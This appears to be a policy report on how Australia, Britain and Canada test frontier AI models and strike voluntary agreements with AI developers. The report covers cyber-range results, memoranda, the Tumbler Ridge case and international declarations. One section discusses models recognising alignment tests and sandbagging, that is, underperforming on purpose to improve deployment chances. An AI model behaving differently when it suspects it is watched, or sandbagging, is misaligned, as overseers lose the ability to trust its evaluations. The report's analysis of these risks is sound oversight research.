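The institutes' budgets are hard to compare because the figures cover different periods, and an institute inside a larger agency can use staff and computers that do not appear in its budget. Australia's AI Safety Institute has its own technical specialists and works with CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. The institute does not state how many people it employs. If a specialist costs A$250,000 a year with overheads, its annual budget of about A$7 million would pay for 28 specialists and leave nothing for computing. Britain's institute had more than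 a hundred technical staff by 2025.

Australia's published work includes joint exercises on how to test models, how models perform in different languages, and the risk that agents leak data, commit fraud or create cyber threats. These exercises improve everyone's methods and give a small team useful practice. For now, though, the British results are the best source for an Australian minister who wants to know how dangerous a recently released model is.

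### A simulated company network, December 2026

On 1 December 2026, AISI, the British institute, published the results of its hardest cyber test so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). In April, a model became the first to complete The Last Ones, an older range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. Zero Energy has stronger defences, and its designers did not plant a route in.

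The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate parts, for corporate, management and research systems. The model started with a connection to the network but no login details. The evaluators told it to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave it no further help.

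| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur gives the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Mathur also calls the network "weakly defended", which is true only of the older range. The "five hours" in some headlines is the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50.

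Twelve runs is a small sample, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all of them, which is enough to estimate a minimum success rate. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of twelve successes in a row is p¹², which is below one in twenty when p is less than about 0.78. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range, under these conditions, is therefore very probably above 78 per cent.

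Some of the test conditions made the task easier than a real attack would be. The safeguards were off. The machines were running automated protection, but no human or AI security team was watching. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so the test began roughly where an intruder would be after gaining a first foothold. Mathur reports that the next version will have two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

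Other conditions may have made the test harder. The network was small and tidy, without the forgotten old systems that attackers like to find in real companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre noted that the network may be more secure than many live ones. The evaluators also did not try to get the best possible performance from the model. AISI treats its results as a minimum, because better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved them.

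Haigh's reading seems about right. He thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. He does not think the test proves that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

A test without safeguards is a fair forecast of what attackers will have next year, even if it overstates what they can get from OpenAI's public service today. Haigh cites the institute's estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, and he expects open models with similar cyber abilities during 2027. A user can strip the safeguards from such a model.

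Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. At the median prices, the computing for all 23 successful runs cost less than $7,000 in total. A small institute could easily afford that if somebody lent it the range and a developer gave it the model.

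### A model that suspects it is being tested

The second result appeared a day later and concerns an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves rather than what it can do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 per cent of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure also appears in a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

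A model can consider that it may be in a test without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still behave as it would anywhere else. The finding is therefore not evidence that Mythos 5.2 hid anything. It also does not show how often the model has the same thought when working for a customer. If the model has it just as often there, the test is more like real use than readers might infer from the number.

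The finding does reduce the value of a clean result. Suppose an institute ran such a test 100 times and saw no bad behaviour. Normally it could conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model misbehaves in no more than about 3 per cent of such cases. But if the model reasoned about being tested in 96 of those runs, only four show how it behaves when it does not. At the same confidence level, four clean runs are compatible with a misbehaviour rate of just over 50 per cent. The true rate is probably far lower, but the test cannot rule out one that high unless the evaluators have other grounds for thinking that suspicion of a test does not change the model's behaviour.

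Anthropic's researchers read a model's internal activity during automated audits and scored how far its awareness of being tested shaped what it did. This awareness influenced a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The objection seems fair, because the 43 per cent could include either a model becoming slightly more polite when observed, which is a nuisance, or one being honest only when observed, which is a serious danger.

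Models might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks a model could do this on a human's instructions or by its own choice, for instance to improve its chances of being deployed.

This affects the two British results very differently. A model cannot fake a break-in, so the Zero Energy successes stand regardless of what the Astra models took the situation to be. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are slightly weaker evidence because a model can fail deliberately, though there is no sign that it did. Good behaviour in an alignment test is the weakest evidence. Even bad behaviour can be ambiguous, because a model that takes a network for a simulation may do things to it that it would not do to a real one.

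AISI has responded by making its tests more realistic. It built a tool that imitates the conditions in which companies use a model. In an earlier trial with four models, including GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, none did much better than chance when asked to tell the simulated coding sessions from genuine ones. Those models are about a year old, and the Mythos 5.2 result suggests that the advantage did not last, at least in that test. Anthropic says that its models' suspicion that they are being tested makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings.

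### Consent, staff and the power to stop a release

British testers can easily lose their access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the American government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported. Anthropic did not supply Mythos 5.1, saying it was available only to a set of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model.

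AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, replied in a letter to a parliamentary committee, acknowledging that the institute had not had access to Mythos 5.1. He said that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release and that its "trusted relationships" still covered models representing the industry's main jumps in capability. This defence would be reasonable if the institute could choose which models to miss, but it did not choose to miss Mythos 5.1.

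The interruption was short. By 11 October the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan said that Britain had worked with the White House to keep its access, as TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reported, and the Cabinet Office announced that evaluations of the latest generation were under way. AISI then tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. The relationships held, with some diplomacy, but the episode showed that a British test needs the consent of both the developer and the developer's government. Britain has more to offer each of them than most middle powers do.

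Staff shortages are easier to deal with, because institutes can share the work. The joint tests in the table come from an international network, and countries can also specialise. Singapore's work on languages covers a weakness that an English-only evaluator would miss. Sharing does not help much with speed, though. If a model beats a range on the first attempt after the range took five months to build, even the best-staffed institute is struggling to keep its tests hard enough for the models.

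The institutes also have no power to act on what they find. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks when AISI published its Zero Energy results, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The prime minister had received the findings shortly before publication. OpenAI responded that it had released the model with stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests and that customers must pass extra checks for wider access. Those measures may well be adequate, but the company decided whether and when to release the model.

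Britain's October measures did not change this. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, as saying that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The government defends the present arrangement by arguing that developers cooperate more readily with scientists than with inspectors, and that findings can improve a product without any order. It credits the AI Security Institute with helping companies strengthen their safeguards. Jailbreaks became harder to find, by a factor of about 40 in one comparison, but the companies had commercial reasons to fix them anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the AI Security Institute.

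A power to block releases would be only as good as the tests behind it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release remains necessary but can no longer be the main safeguard. It recommends putting more weight on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and renewing permission at intervals. Each of these requires information that only the developer has and would have to keep supplying long after launch. Australia now proposes to make some evaluation mandatory, but institutes elsewhere get only what developers have agreed to give them.

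## What do agreements between governments and AI developers commit each side to?

A government usually records what a developer has agreed to give it in a memorandum of understanding, which has no legal force. The memoranda of 2025 and 2026 commit both sides to cooperate but include little measurable commitment from the companies, although a few clauses on access to models and on data centres are firmer. Canada has gone further with one developer, Cohere, by buying shares in it.

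Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed four memoranda with AI developers in 2025. The first, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, is mainly about public services but also continues Anthropic's research with AISI. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities*, signed in June, also covers defence. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, signed in July, has a section on data centres. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, signed in December, is the most specific.

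Australia signed agreements with Anthropic on 1 April 2026 and with Microsoft three weeks later. Other countries' agreements are narrower. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Singapore and Microsoft signed a memorandum on safety and security in June. Canada's memorandum with Cohere is about using the company's AI across the federal government, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025).

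### The clauses by subject and strength

The verb in a commitment determines whether anyone can tell that a company has failed to meet it. An official can check whether a company that "will provide" a model has done so, but a company that "will explore" something can fulfil its commitment by holding one meeting.

| Subject | Firm ("will") | Intention ("intends to", "will seek to") | Exploration ("will explore", "may include") |
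| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model access and testing | Google DeepMind gives AISI priority access; Cohere gives its models to British research fellows | None | Microsoft and Singapore look for ways to test frontier models |
| Sharing of risk findings | Google DeepMind and Anthropic with AISI; Microsoft with Australia's institute | Anthropic with Australia's institute | OpenAI and Cohere with AISI |
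| Use in public services | Google DeepMind supports research on AI in education | Google DeepMind builds a version of Gemini for English schools; Microsoft keeps working with Australia's public service | Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Google DeepMind in Britain; Anthropic in Australia; Cohere in Canada |
| Data centres and investment | Microsoft and Anthropic follow Australia's expectations for data centres | Microsoft keeps expanding its computing capacity in Australia | OpenAI takes part in Britain's AI Growth Zones |
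| Research funding | None | Anthropic supports Australian research, with no sum named | Microsoft and Australia look for ways to support research |

Only Google DeepMind firmly promises a safety institute access to its models, and none of the four British texts mentions testing before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have nonetheless given AISI unreleased models. The American government has been more explicit. Its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI provide for testing both before and after release, according to Avcıoğlu (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, xAI to give US early access to AI models*.

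Companies can also promise more in their announcements than in the signed text. In its memorandum with Anthropic, the Australian Government (2026) says only that the parties "intend to cooperate", including through "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies such as the AI Safety Institute. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its own announcement that it would share its findings on risks and take part in joint evaluations, as it does with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. A minister who wanted to hold Anthropic to joint evaluations would therefore have to cite the announcement rather than the memorandum.

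The Australian Government (2026) got firmer wording from Microsoft than from Anthropic. Microsoft "will engage" in technical exchanges, including on how to evaluate high-risk capabilities, and "commits to meeting" the government's expectations for data centres, while Anthropic "will align" with them. Microsoft also intends to study emotional dependency on companion chatbots with the institute. One likely reason for the firmer wording is that Microsoft has more at stake in Australia. It has operated there for more than 40 years, announced an A$5 billion investment in 2023 and already has a supply contract with the federal government.

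The governments promise even less than the companies. Australia's agreements rule out any preferential treatment in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions, and neither Britain nor Australia gives up its freedom to legislate. Australia proposed mandatory rules for frontier developers seven months after it signed with Anthropic, without breaking any promise. The companies get regular contact with ministers, good publicity and an early idea of what the government might want to buy.

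### Google DeepMind's memorandum, clause by clause

The agreement with the firmest promise of access is between the British technology secretary, on behalf of the Crown, and Google LLC. It runs for 36 months, until about December 2028.

The opening section covers public services. Google DeepMind "may offer" engineers to government departments, will explore a "Gemini for Government" product with Google Cloud, and "will seek to develop" a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. If the company did none of this, the government could buy from another supplier, but it would struggle to show that Google had broken a commitment, because a company can explore a product and decide against it.

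The wording on science is stronger. British researchers "will receive priority access" to tools such as AlphaGenome, which analyses DNA, and the weather model WeatherNext. If the access never came, officials would notice and could complain in public, but researchers would have no claim to compensation and would have to use whatever Google offers everyone else.

In the security section, Google DeepMind promises AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models, which is the commitment that matters most for frontier risk. The text does not define "priority", so Google could hand over a model one day before launch, with all its safeguards on, and say that AISI had priority because no other outsider got the model sooner. A single run on AISI's hardest cyber range can take longer than that. To be enforceable, the clause would need a minimum period of access before launch and a rule about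 which version of the model Google must supply.

The same section provides for exchanges of information on "indicators of accelerating AI progress". These could cover how much AI is speeding up Google's own research, which is very hard for outsiders to find out. But Google would choose what to tell AISI, and AISI could not easily know what Google had left out.

The general terms remove most of the ways a government might respond if Google does not deliver. The memorandum is not legally binding, creates no financial commitments, and has no review date or complaints procedure. Taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google in competitive processes, so a minister would struggle to justify marking Google down in a tender for failing to supply a model. There is a good reason for this clause, since companies might otherwise sign memoranda to win contracts.

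If Google did nothing for three years, the technology secretary could demand an explanation from Demis Hassabis, who signed the agreement for the company. The secretary could also tell Parliament, end the cooperation or propose a law. The threat of a law is probably the strongest of these options, but only while companies believe the government has the parliamentary time and the will to pass one.

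### Two pledges made to the public

The Dumfries House Principles began in September 2026, when King Charles III hosted AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on relations between the United States and Europe, then held confidential discussions with the participants. The King launched the ten principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that helped develop them.

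The principles are broad. They require AI to serve people and the environment and to be "safe, honest and transparent by design". Humans must keep control because the "stakes are ultimate", and developers must address "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). According to the launch statement in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the principles are not meant to "prescribe a regulatory system".

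It is unclear whether any company signed. Citing the BBC, LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* says they agreed to the principles. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), a much less established source, reports that no company has formally signed, which is consistent with the launch statement not mentioning signatures.

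Signing the King's principles would make little practical difference, because they give companies nothing to report and no deadlines. Even the most concrete principle, as Freedom Bunker describes it, leaves the work to governments, calling for international agreement on red lines for bioweapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems. The White House Accord of September 2026, by contrast, did eventually include dates. The King's principles may still be of some use to politicians who want to quote them when challenging a company, and Hassabis welcomed them for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about values.

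Canada's Responsible Data Centre Development Principles are narrower and easier to check. *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that 23 companies had signed when the AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced the principles on 3 September. The signatories include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, as well as Canadian operators such as Bell and Telus. They promise that new data centres will not raise residents' power prices, will use as little water as possible and will bring lasting local benefits. They also promise to disclose more about each project's local impact.

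The pledge covers data centres that a company uses as well as those it builds, so a developer such as Anthropic cannot avoid it by renting. Residents can also measure electricity bills and water use, although it is harder to prove that a particular data centre raised a bill. The pledge does not cover what the models run in the data centres can do. A government can also require such commitments by law. Hemmadi's newspaper, The Logic, has reported that Ontario will charge new data centres more for power and make them invest in local communities.

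### Regulator, customer, host and investor

Governments that sign memoranda with AI companies are often their customers too. British officials use OpenAI's GPT-4o in a tool that sorts public responses to consultations, according to DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. Anthropic is helping to build an assistant for GOV.UK, the British government's website, and says the project builds on its memorandum. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* raises the worry that regulators who depend on a company's tools will be more inclined to favour it. Britain reduces that risk by dealing with several suppliers.

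Canada combines more roles in its dealings with one company, Cohere. As a customer, the federal government is introducing Cohere's AI across the public service. As a host, it gave Cohere up to C$240 million in 2024 for computing. It now plans to help Canadian AI companies get 500 megawatts of capacity by buying some or giving financial guarantees. As a regulator, it has introduced a bill on social media and AI chatbots and another on privacy. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) reports that the November budget proposes C$176.3 million over five years for a commission to oversee both. Cohere sells mainly to businesses and governments, so the chatbot rules may hardly affect it, but the privacy rules probably would.

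On 29 October Canada became an investor as well. Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that the government would put up to C$1.6 billion into Cohere, as part of a C$7 billion funding round that values the company at about C$35.7 billion. The stake will belong to the Canada Development Investment Corporation, a state-owned company, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*. If the government pays the full amount and gets ordinary shares at that valuation, it will own about 4.5 per cent:

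1.6 ÷ 35.7 ≈ 0.045

A holding that small is unlikely to give the government control of Cohere, but it does create a financial interest in how the government's own regulators behave. If an investigation or a new rule cut Cohere's value by a tenth, the fully paid stake would lose about C$160 million, almost as much as the commission's five-year budget. The government's shares would also become more valuable if rules burdened Cohere's foreign rivals more than Cohere itself. Even if Canadian officials act properly, people will have reason to question their motives whenever a decision suits Cohere.

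The government's main argument for the stake is sovereignty. Carney said Canada would not wait for others to decide the future of AI, and pointed to the risks of only a few companies and countries having the most powerful models (Boursorama, *IA*, 2026). A domestic supplier would give Canadian businesses and departments more choice and more control over sensitive data. The government also says it is investing on commercial terms, alongside private investors such as Nvidia, Bell and Germany's Schwarz Group, so ministers did not set the price alone. Solomon told BetaKit (*Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake*) that the deal gives Canada "a seat at the table to control and build this technology", which sounds optimistic for a 4.5 per cent stake.

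Another argument for the stake is that it lets Ottawa withhold money, which the memoranda do not. The government will pay in stages that depend on milestones, and Cohere must report regularly on its commitments. Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* lists these as at least 1,000 new technical jobs, C$1.7 billion for computing infrastructure by 2030, and keeping its headquarters and incorporation in Canada. The safety commitment, to "continue working with" the Canadian AI Safety Institute, has no numerical target and is as vague as anything in the memoranda.

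The government will not publish the contract's terms, according to BetaKit's *Q&A* with Solomon, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are stricter than the press release. BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* reports that some in the industry have objected to this secrecy and to the government favouring particular companies. The secrecy is the more serious problem for AI safety. Holding the shares through a separate corporation is a sensible precaution, but Solomon signed the 2025 memorandum with Cohere, announced the data-centre pledge that Cohere joined, and has defended the investment in interviews. The new commission would need considerable independence from ministers for its decisions about Cohere to be credible.

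### Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

The most systematic evidence concerns promises that companies made to the American government. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues turned eight commitments from 2023 into a scoring rubric and applied it to what 16 companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over half, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

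These scores reflect what companies disclose as much as what they do. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't publish how would score zero, and there can be good security reasons not to publish. The results are therefore poor evidence that eleven companies left their models unprotected. They more strongly suggest that a government relying on public information cannot tell which companies kept the promise. A middle power without its own access would be in that position.

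Promises to publish something are easier to check, and companies seem to keep them more often. Sixteen companies promised at Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, though these may not all be the same companies. Publishing a framework is easier for a company than delaying a product to comply with it.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

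The best-known Canadian failure of voluntary standards involves OpenAI's decision about when to call the police. On 10 February 2026, a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, including five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then shot herself. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had closed the user's account in June 2025 after its systems flagged concerning behaviour, but had not told the police.

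The user then opened a second account. OpenAI gave the chat logs to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police.

OpenAI and the people suing it disagree about what its staff concluded in June 2025. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that victims and school staff allege in lawsuits that an automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that an internal safety team recommended telling the police, and that the company's leaders overruled the team. It also reports that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, denied the plaintiffs' claim that the company's head of global affairs took part in the original decision. OpenAI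 says it did not identify "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a report. One of its vice-presidents wrote to Solomon that the case had fallen below that threshold, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Sued by Families of Canada Shooting Victims* (2026).

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that anyone who wants to know how well voluntary standards work should talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge. His criticism holds even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. In that case the company broke no promise, and a compliance score would have shown no violation. OpenAI set its own threshold for reporting to the authorities and decided for itself that the case fell below it, and its privacy policy allowed a report without requiring one.

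Planning a shooting does not take an advanced model, but the case is relevant to frontier risk because developers' safety frameworks work in a similar way. The company defines the level of danger that calls for action and then judges whether a model has reached it.

Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that, since the shooting, OpenAI has promised to notify the authorities of credible threats. This commitment is also voluntary, and OpenAI still decides which threats are "credible" unless a law defines the term.

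British Columbia has also found that a company can leave a government's request for information unmet. Its privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for information about the company's policies and its dealings with the attacker, and OpenAI did not provide it. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and issued a binding order in September. OpenAI then asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The commissioner had not obtained the documents by the end of October, but a judge would at least have to decide whether OpenAI must hand them over, a recourse that no memorandum gives a government.

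British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had also refused to give the government the chat history, Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. The province sued in California, OpenAI's home state, in September. In November the company asked a judge to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits and keep the chats sealed. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports that the company argued conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment free-speech protection as books and video games. The outcome may therefore depend partly on US constitutional law.

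### What voluntary access has delivered

Voluntary cooperation has nevertheless given governments things that would be hard to get by compulsion. AISI's tests of unreleased models are the clearest example. According to Avcıoğlu, the American centre for AI standards had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. In October, when OpenAI announced an agreement with Poland's NASK research institute, it said its work with the British and American institutes had helped to find and fix security vulnerabilities in AI agents.

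Joint research depends on goodwill even more than testing does, because a law could force a developer to hand over a model but could hardly force its scientists to have good ideas about how to examine it. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes plans for the two organisations to share data and publish together on how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

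Companies have also contributed money, though not through the memoranda. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems act as intended. With support from Microsoft and others, the fund had reached £27 million by February 2026 and was backing 60 projects in eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. About a fifth of the fund comes from a company whose models AISI tests. This is a conflict of interest, but a milder one than if OpenAI paid the testers, because the grants go to outside researchers.

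Most of this cooperation also helps the companies, which get free testing and safer products. They have been much slower to share information that could embarrass them or be used against them in court. OpenAI told Australia in September about a breach that happened in June, and it is still contesting the order in British Columbia. None of the six British and Australian memoranda requires a company to report an incident by a deadline.

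## How do middle powers work with other governments, and what influence does it give them?

A middle power that gets little from a developer on its own can try acting with other governments. By December 2026, this cooperation had produced shared testing methods, joint security warnings and two large declarations on frontier AI, but no rule that a developer must follow. In June 2026, the American government got two of the most capable models switched off worldwide with only a letter. Experts disagree about how much of this gap in influence middle powers can close. The cases so far suggest that middle powers can influence how developers test and protect their models, but hardly ever whether developers build or release them.

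### Joint tests, agreements and warnings

The main arrangement for technical cooperation between governments is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission, but not India. They launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the members renamed it about a year later.

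The members have run three rounds of joint tests. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried a common method on one of Meta's Llama models. The second round checked whether safeguards held up in ten languages, and the third tested AI agents. The first two rounds used open-weight models, which the institutes could download without permission. This makes it easier to compare methods, because if Japan and Kenya get different scores from identical files, the difference must come from how they tested or from chance. But these exercises reveal little about the newest closed models, for which each institute still depends on its own arrangements with developers.

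Governments have started to give the network a more official role. The G7 text that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published in Japanese mentions the network when discussing how to make countries' risk assessments easier to compare. The G7 moves slowly on the subject. CP24 (2026) reported that its digital ministers acknowledged "certain risks" from AI in May 2026. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027.

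Agreements between two governments are easier to reach, and Canada has made several. In 2024 it agreed with Britain to bring their safety institutes closer together, according to the *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence* from ISED, Canada's industry department. One visible result is that the Canadian institute later helped fund Britain's Alignment Project. A joint Canada-EU council first met in December 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025). Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) announced a declaration of intent with Germany two months later.

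On 12 June 2026 Carney and Macron announced an agreement on exchanging classified information, including on AI, according to the Prime Minister of Canada (2026). This may be the agreement most relevant to frontier risk, because findings about weapons or hacking are often secret and officials need a legal basis for passing them to another country.

Friendly relations do not guarantee common positions. In April, Macron and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, agreed to deepen cooperation on the safety and security risks of AI models, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Seven months later, Japan declined to sign Macron's declaration on that subject.

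The closest partnership is the Five Eyes, through which Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States share intelligence. In June 2026 their cyber security agencies warned that AI was shortening the time between discovering a vulnerability and using it in an attack. Assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date in months, according to ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement*, a summary from Australia's signals agency. The agencies told organisations' leaders to strengthen basic security and reduce their exposure. This is sensible advice for possible victims, but it puts no obligation on the companies that make the models. The partners presumably share much more in private.

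### Two declarations with different signatories

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, says that Canada's Mark Carney agreed to join within ten minutes of getting Støre's message. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders endorsed the text. They want mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluators with enough access to do their work, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold. The leaders did not say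 what the thresholds should be.

The day after its launch, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Many of the analysts cited by Reporter.gr doubt that a global standards body could achieve much without the American and Chinese governments. They have a point, since the countries pushing hardest for controls mostly use frontier AI rather than make it.

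Macron took a different approach on 9 November and invited the companies. The meeting ended with the Paris call for AI safety and security, which has three areas of agreement. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments:

- Governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for evaluating advanced models. It will cover cyber attacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical misuse, and loss of control. They will publish results that are not sensitive in standard formats, in a public repository.
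- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and have a way to interrupt a model. Policymakers will clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.
- The signatories will strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, and will study a new mechanism for international cooperation. Governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

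The repository could be the most useful part for small countries. An institute with 28 specialists cannot test every important model, but it can read other institutes' test results if the formats are comparable. Global News notes that companies' own warnings about their models are often cryptic.

The other commitments are weaker than they look. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French communiqué includes no timetable and no penalties. In the case of the Australian breach, OpenAI would have been committed to better incident reporting if the Paris call had existed in June, but without a deadline it could still have argued that telling the Australian government in September was soon enough.

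Press reports disagree about whether Japan signed. Global News lists it among the governments that endorsed the call. But according to the Canadian prime minister's office, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed, as reported in Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, names the same six countries. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, confirmed that Japan had decided not to sign, saying that nobody should prejudge a particular approach at this stage (Sada El-Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*). The confusion may have arisen because Takaichi took part in the meeting by video and a Japanese company, Sakana AI, did sign.

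| Party | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris call, November 2026 (first signatories) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada, Finland, Norway | Signed | Signed |
| Australia, Germany, Singapore | Signed | Not on the list |
| France | Not on the list | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Not on the list | Took part in the meeting, not on the list |
| United States | Not on the list | Treasury secretary took part, did not sign |
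| China | Not on the list | Did not sign |
| AI companies | None | Ten, including Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI |

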